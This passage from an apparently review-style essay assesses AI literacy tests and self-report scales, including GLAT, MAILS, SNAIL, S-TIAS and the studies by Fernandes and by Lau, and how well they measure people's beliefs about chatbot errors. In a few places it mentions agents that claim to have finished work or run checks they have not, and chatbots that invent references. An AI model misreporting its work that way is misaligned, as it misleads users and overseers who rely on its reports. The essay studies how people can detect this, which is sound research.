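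A test question can stop being useful because nearly everyone knows the answer, even if the answer key is still correct. In Finney and colleagues' study, 89% of students could already say what generative AI is. GLAT is most precise for students somewhat below the average of its original sample, and Jin and colleagues expect it to need updates as students learn more. *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test* also notes that definitions, concepts and the public's familiarity with AI are all changing quickly.

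Questions about mechanisms probably stay valid longest. Language models have generated text one token at a time for years, through many changes in what they get right. Test developers who want a lasting test therefore have good reason to prefer questions about mechanisms and definitions. But users need conditional beliefs to decide which answers to check, and those beliefs go out of date first. A test may therefore stay valid for years because it leaves out much of what would help people rely on a chatbot appropriately.

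### Why one key may not fit every model

Even on a single day, the right answer can depend on the model. For example, a question about whether a chatbot's stated confidence is a good guide to its accuracy would need different answer keys for different models. In the ConfidenceBench test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, one Google model had one of the two best scores for stated confidence and another had the worst, so knowing which company made a model isn't enough to answer the question.

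Literacy tests have only begun to cover agents. The test that Finney and colleagues gave included three questions, added by staff at Auburn University, on how agentic AI differs from other AI and what its main challenge is. Between 41% and 49% of students answered each one correctly. A question on whether agents often claim to have finished work that they haven't would be much harder to score. If one agent did this in 1% of its tasks and another in half of them, "yes" would be right only for people who use the second. Someone who gives the same answer for both has missed the difference between them, which matters most.

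Researchers could avoid a fixed answer key by asking about a particular product. Shortly before the study, they would measure how often it makes a certain kind of error, then score people by how far their estimates are from the measured rate. Suppose one chatbot invents 2% of its references and another invents 40%. Someone who expects 30% from both is 28 points too pessimistic about the first and 10 points too optimistic about the second. On a test with a fixed answer key, that person would get the point for knowing that chatbots invent references.

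Questions that compare two kinds of answer may need revising less often. For example, researchers could ask people whether a chatbot without web search is more likely to get an obscure dissertation title wrong or the capital of France. Error rates will differ between models, but the order should be the same for most of them, because models learn often-repeated facts more easily. Researchers would still have to check the order for each model they use. A correct answer also wouldn't show that a person knows how large the difference is, and users need a rough idea of its size to decide whether checking an answer is worth the time.

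## Self-report scales of AI literacy, critical use and trust

On a self-report scale, respondents read statements about themselves, such as "I can identify hallucinations in data generated by GenAI", and rate how much they agree, often from 1 to 5. Researchers then average the ratings, so they don't need an answer key that could go out of date.

Researchers have to ask people what they believe, so self-report isn't a flaw in itself. It matters more whether the statements people rate are about AI or about themselves. If people agree that chatbots often invent references, a researcher can compare that belief with how often chatbots do so, whereas agreeing that they can spot invented references expresses a belief about themselves. Most AI literacy scales consist mainly of statements about the respondent's own skills.

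How people rate their own skills also depends on the standard they have in mind. A programmer who knows how much of a model's behaviour remains unexplained may rate their understanding of how AI works as 3, while someone who has used a chatbot for a week may rate theirs as 5.

### Three general scales

AILS, by Wang, Rau and Yuan, has 12 statements about awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. SNAIL, by Laupichler and colleagues, has 31 statements about technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. *MAILS* (2023) introduced the Meta AI Literacy Scale, for which Carolus and colleagues wrote 60 statements about AI literacy and 12 about psychological skills such as problem solving and managing emotions. Its subscales cover using, understanding, detecting and creating AI, AI ethics, and people's confidence that they can solve problems and manage themselves when dealing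 with AI. Carolus and colleagues collected answers from 300 German-speaking adults.

None of these subscales focuses on errors or names a failure mode such as hallucination or sycophancy. A single statement may concern AI's limitations, but it would have little effect on an average of a dozen or more. All three scales cover AI in general and date from about the time ChatGPT appeared, which may explain why they don't specifically address the ways chatbots fail.

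The subscales on understanding come closest to measuring beliefs about how AI works, but they measure how well people think they understand AI, not what they think it does. An engineer who builds chatbots and someone who is sure that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database can both honestly report that they understand chatbots well.

### Self-ratings and test scores

If self-ratings reflected knowledge, people who rated themselves higher would do better on knowledge tests. In a review completed in September 2026, Verí pooled three correlations between questionnaire self-ratings and test scores.

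| Questionnaire | Test | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MAILS** | A test for university students by Hornberger and colleagues | 120 | 0.21 |
| **MAILS** | AICOS | 514 | 0.04 |
| **Short MAILS** | AICOS-S | 2,131 | 0.05 |

The pooled correlation between self-ratings and test scores is 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. The interval is wide because the method allows for differences between studies, and three studies provide little information about how large those differences are. A simpler method gives an interval from 0.018 to 0.092, which excludes zero. The relation looks weak in these samples either way, since even a correlation of 0.156 would mean that self-ratings account for about 2% of the variance in test scores.

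The largest study supplies 77% of the weight in the pooled correlation, and its published figures are inconsistent. A correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people should have a p-value of about 0.02, but the study reports 0.11, which would fit a sample of about 1,000. If only that many people had completed both measures, the pooled correlation would still be about 0.06, so the discrepancy matters little for the main result.

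Measurement error doesn't explain the weak relation either. Even if the short questionnaire's reliability were as low as 0.7, correcting for error in both it and AICOS-S would raise their correlation only from 0.05 to 0.07. AICOS and AICOS-S also correlate at 0.58 and 0.59 with another knowledge test, so the tests measure something in common.

Three studies from one research programme are still a weak basis for conclusions about self-report in general. All three used a version of MAILS and tested German-speaking adults. If the wording of MAILS leads people to overrate themselves, all three would have the same problem. The tests also cover AI broadly, so the results don't show how well people can rate their own ability to judge a chatbot's answers. Verí identified other studies that might qualify but had not extracted their results.

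Zhang and colleagues' study of 288 teachers provides some independent evidence. It compared four kinds of self-rating with three kinds of test score, and the 12 correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Teachers' ratings of how well they could evaluate AI correlated at only 0.10 with their scores on evaluating what AI can do. Verí excluded this study from the main analysis because it didn't report a correlation between total scores. Adding the average of the 12 correlations raises the pooled figure to 0.079, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.181.

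Verí concludes that researchers have no basis for using self-ratings in place of test scores. That seems right, and it doesn't require the true correlation between the two to be zero.

### Self-rated literacy and overconfidence

People might misjudge their general knowledge of AI and still know which of their AI-assisted answers were right. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) compared self-rated AI literacy with people's judgement of their own answers in two studies, reported in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*.

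In the first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and had to send GPT-4o at least one prompt for each. They rated their confidence in every answer, estimated at the end how many they had got right, and then completed SNAIL. On average they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7, and people working without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

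In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores and added a group without AI. On average, the 245 people with GPT-4o got 13.3 questions right and estimated 17.1. The 207 people without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four questions, so this study provides no evidence that using AI made people more overconfident.

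The table shows how the three SNAIL subscales correlated with two measures of judgement among the people who used GPT-4o. Overestimation is the estimated score minus the actual one. AUC is higher when people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and it averaged 0.62 in both studies. Correlations marked "n.s." have a p-value above 0.05.

| Self-rating | Overestimation, study 1 | Overestimation, study 2 | AUC, study 1 | AUC, study 2 |
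|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical understanding** | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.10 (n.s.) | −0.21 |
| **Critical appraisal** | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.14 | 0.03 (n.s.) | −0.12 (n.s.) |
| **Practical application** | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.05 (n.s.) | −0.15 |

People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores slightly more. A rating one standard deviation higher went with an extra overestimate of less than one question in 20, by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations. None of the three self-ratings clearly predicted how many questions people got right.

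In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The studies don't show that literacy causes overconfidence, or even that the two are related, because SNAIL measures self-rated literacy. Someone who tends to rate themselves highly will report both a good understanding of AI and a good score. Participants also completed SNAIL after the task, so those who thought they had done well may have rated their AI skills more generously. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with little knowledge may overestimate it. They didn't give SNAIL to the group without AI, so the studies can't show whether the same relation appears when people work alone.

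The AUC result in the second study is harder to explain by a habit of claiming high scores, because raising every confidence rating by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged. But people who are nearly certain of everything have little room to rate their right answers higher than their wrong ones, and in that study people with higher average confidence tended to have a lower AUC (a correlation of −0.23).

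Neither study measured how often people accepted GPT-4o's right and wrong answers. But people's confidence in their final answers probably reflects in large part their confidence in GPT-4o, because 59% of participants in the first study described relying on it heavily, often by copying in the question and taking its answer.

Fernandes and colleagues also measured a general belief about error directly, though they gave it little attention. Before the task, participants in the first study expected GPT-4o alone to get about 16.5 of the 20 questions right. Afterwards their average estimate was 17.7, but the model's actual score was 13.7. The standard deviations are too large for a scale that ends at 20, so the averages must include some impossible answers above 20, but most participants still seem to have overestimated the model. This belief could explain why they overestimated their own scores,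 and researchers can check it against the facts, which they can't do with a rating of one's own technical understanding. The published correlations don't include it.

### A scale of critical habits

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a self-report scale. Lau, Low and colleagues developed a 13-item scale in six studies with 1,341 people and compared its scores with performance on a fact-checking task. Five items are about checking, such as "I often look at the sources of AI content before I rely on it". Four are about trying to understand how AI produces its answers, and four are about AI's effects on society and the environment. The total score is the average of the three subscales.

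The scale has no items on hallucination, sycophancy or any kind of question that AI tends to get wrong. It mostly records habits. Someone may check AI content because they know that chatbots invent references, because their employer requires it, or because they check everything they read. Lau and colleagues based some of the items on a general scale of critical thinking habits, and scores on the two scales correlated at 0.70.

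Lau and colleagues dropped some items that came closer to beliefs about errors. These items were about checking whether AI information is still up to date, staying sceptical until sure that it is accurate, and wondering whether responses are biased. The first two fitted more than one subscale, and the third didn't fit the one it was written for. Those are sound reasons for dropping an item from a scale with clear subscales, but they are unrelated to whether the item predicts good decisions.

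Items about frequent checking may also give low scores to people who know exactly what to check. In the earlier example, user C checked only the chatbot's citations and lost less overall than someone who checked every answer. C would have to disagree with "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear", or at least agree less strongly. The total score can also hide a lack of checking. A person who never checks anything, but is curious about how AI works and worries about its effects, could score 1 on checking and 5 on the other subscales, for a total of 3.7 out of 5.

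Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 between tests one week apart and 0.65 between tests two weeks apart. They had almost no correlation (0.01) with a measure of how much people try to present themselves well. This makes it less likely that high scorers claimed good habits just to look good, although people can overestimate how much they check without trying to impress anyone.

### The fact-checking task

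In the sixth study, 191 people saw 12 statements in a GPT-4o chatbot's window and marked each one "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Unsure". Six were true (e.g. sharks are older than trees) and six were false (e.g. George Mallory reached the top of Everest in 1922). The chatbot gave a working link to a relevant page for half of the statements, and a broken link, a link to an irrelevant page or no link for the rest. Lau and colleagues assigned the links at random.

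People who scored one point higher on the scale judged 6.9 percentage points more of the statements correctly, or a little less than one extra statement in every 12. The scale accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy. The checking subscale alone accounted for 8%, while the subscale on ethics and society had no clear relation to accuracy.

This is a better test than many experiments on overreliance because it has equal numbers of true and false statements. Someone who marked every statement "Incorrect", or every statement "Correct", would get half of them right, so general suspicion can't produce a high score.

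But Lau and colleagues counted "Unsure" as a wrong answer. A person who judges eight of twelve statements correctly and marks the other four "Unsure" scores 67%. If they guessed on those four instead, they would get two more right on average and score 83% without knowing anything more. A gain of 6.9 points would require only about 1.7 such guesses. The scoring also treats someone who is unsure about Mallory the same as someone who believes the false claim, although only the second has relied on it.

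The statements with relevant links provide some evidence that higher scorers weren't just guessing more often, which would have increased their definite mistakes. On these statements, people who scored one point higher gave 3.5 percentage points more correct answers and 3.5 points fewer "Unsure" answers, so their rate of definite mistakes didn't change. Neither of these differences is statistically significant. For the checking subscale alone, correct answers rose by 4.7 points (p = 0.01) and "Unsure" answers fell by 2.4, which would mean 2.3 points fewer definite mistakes.

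The relation was strongest where the chatbot gave no useful link. There, people who scored one point higher were right 10.3 percentage points more often. Lau and colleagues suggest that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, even though the instructions said they didn't need other AI tools or search engines. This is possible, but the researchers measured checking only by asking people about it afterwards, and the scale accounted for just 2% of the differences in how much checking people reported. High scorers may also have known more about history and science, which Lau and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure. The researchers also didn't report how often people marked these statements "Unsure", so more guessing by high scorers could account for part of the difference.

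The accuracy result therefore suggests some selectivity but doesn't establish it. Lau and colleagues could test it more directly with their existing data by calculating how often high and low scorers marked statements "Correct", separately for true and false statements. This analysis would still test whether a habit, rather than a belief about model errors, goes with good judgement.

### Hallucination, reliance and trust

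At least one literacy scale mentions hallucination. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale for Nurses*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used answers from 1,122 nurses in Taiwan to develop a 24-item scale. Its subscale on identifying risks includes "I can identify hallucinations in data generated by GenAI" and similar items about faulty reasoning, unrepresentative training data and bias.

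Nurses can hardly know how well they identify hallucinations, because they know only about the ones they caught. A nurse who has caught two obvious hallucinations and missed ten subtle ones may honestly give herself the highest rating. A colleague who understands that hallucinations are often hard to spot has the more accurate belief, and may rate herself lower because of it. The item could therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

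Similarly, another item gives nurses a higher "responsible use" score if they say they can use AI to get specific care recommendations as a clinical reference. A nurse who avoids asking for such recommendations because she expects errors might score lower, whether or not her caution is justified.

Chu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the scale and the short form of MAILS. Both are self-ratings, and short MAILS had almost no relation to AICOS-S scores in Verí's review. The correlation may mostly mean that nurses who are confident about AI in general are also confident about AI in nursing. To find out whether the hallucination item measures anything useful, researchers would have to give nurses patient notes or summaries with some invented details and compare their ratings on the item with how well they find those details.

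Hou and colleagues' scale asks undergraduates who have just solved a problem with generative AI how reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative their use was. Questions about a recent task should be easier to answer than questions about general ability. The developers analysed 1,530 responses from one activity and 1,173 from another. Verí rates the scale's coverage of reliance as "strong". But a student who reports being cautious may have doubted right answers as often as wrong ones. Researchers could use the scale to describe how people worked, alongside a record of which answers they accepted.

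S-TIAS measures trust in an AI system with three items. McGrath and colleagues shortened it from a 12-item scale and found that people's ratings changed when a system was made more or less trustworthy. The ratings also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Researchers can't tell from a single rating whether that intention is sensible, because people who trust a system may accept its wrong answers as well as its right ones. A short scale is more useful for repeated measurement. Researchers could ask about trust before and after people see a system's errors, or compare trust in accurate and inaccurate systems, to test whether trust changes as much as it should.

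*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* shows how self-reported outcomes can mislead. Shahin Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates and sorted them into strategic (34%), instrumental (31%), dialogic (30%) and dependent (4.5%) users of AI for writing. Strategic users, who evaluate AI output critically and keep control of their ideas, scored lowest on every writing outcome. Hossain explains that students rated their own outcomes, and that the survey statements typically used in this research are about what students achieve by using AI. A student who uses AI sparingly will agree with fewer of these statements, regardless of how well she writes.

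This explanation is convincing, but it means the study has no evidence that strategic use leads to better writing. The outcomes also did not include whether students accepted correct suggestions and rejected wrong ones. Hossain reports that AI literacy predicts which type of user a student is. Some of that relation may come from overlap between the measures, because the types differ in how critically students say they use AI, and the six-item literacy measure partly covers evaluating it.

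### Coverage of the existing instruments

Verí rated how well the content of 20 instruments, including questionnaires and tests, covers four areas. The table gives the ratings for some of the instruments.

| | Knowledge and use | Checking claims | Reliance | Supervising agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AILS** | Strong | Partial | Weak | None |
| **SNAIL** | Strong | Partial | Weak | None |
| **MAILS** | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
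| **GLAT** | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| **AICOS** | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| **Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale** | Partial | Strong | Partial | None |
| **Hou and colleagues' reliance scale** | Partial | Partial | Strong | None |
| **S-TIAS** | None | None | Partial | None |
| **Bogart and colleagues' work scenarios** | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |

No instrument fully covers all four areas. The closest is an assessment by Bogart and colleagues for US Navy robotics training, which covers each area at least partly. It uses realistic work scenarios and, in that setting, revealed more about people's applied skills than general AI literacy tests did. But it suits only one kind of job and has no norms for other groups.

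Supervising agents has the least coverage, and 17 of the 20 instruments don't cover it at all. Verí includes skills such as limiting what an agent may change, noticing when its plan no longer fits the facts, and asking for evidence that it ran the checks it reports. The last skill requires some awareness that agents can report work they haven't done.

One person made the ratings, and no second reader checked them. They describe what each instrument covers, not how well it works. Hou and colleagues' scale is rated "strong" on reliance because it is about reliance, not because it predicts good decisions. The map also has no separate column for beliefs about particular failures. Among the self-report scales, the nurses' scale would partly belong there, and so would AILIS, a 39-item scale by Alon and Levkovich with items on missing evidence, factual errors and out-of-date information. But both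 rely on people's reports of their own skills or practices, so neither would show whether a person expects a chatbot to invent a reference or to agree with them when they are wrong.
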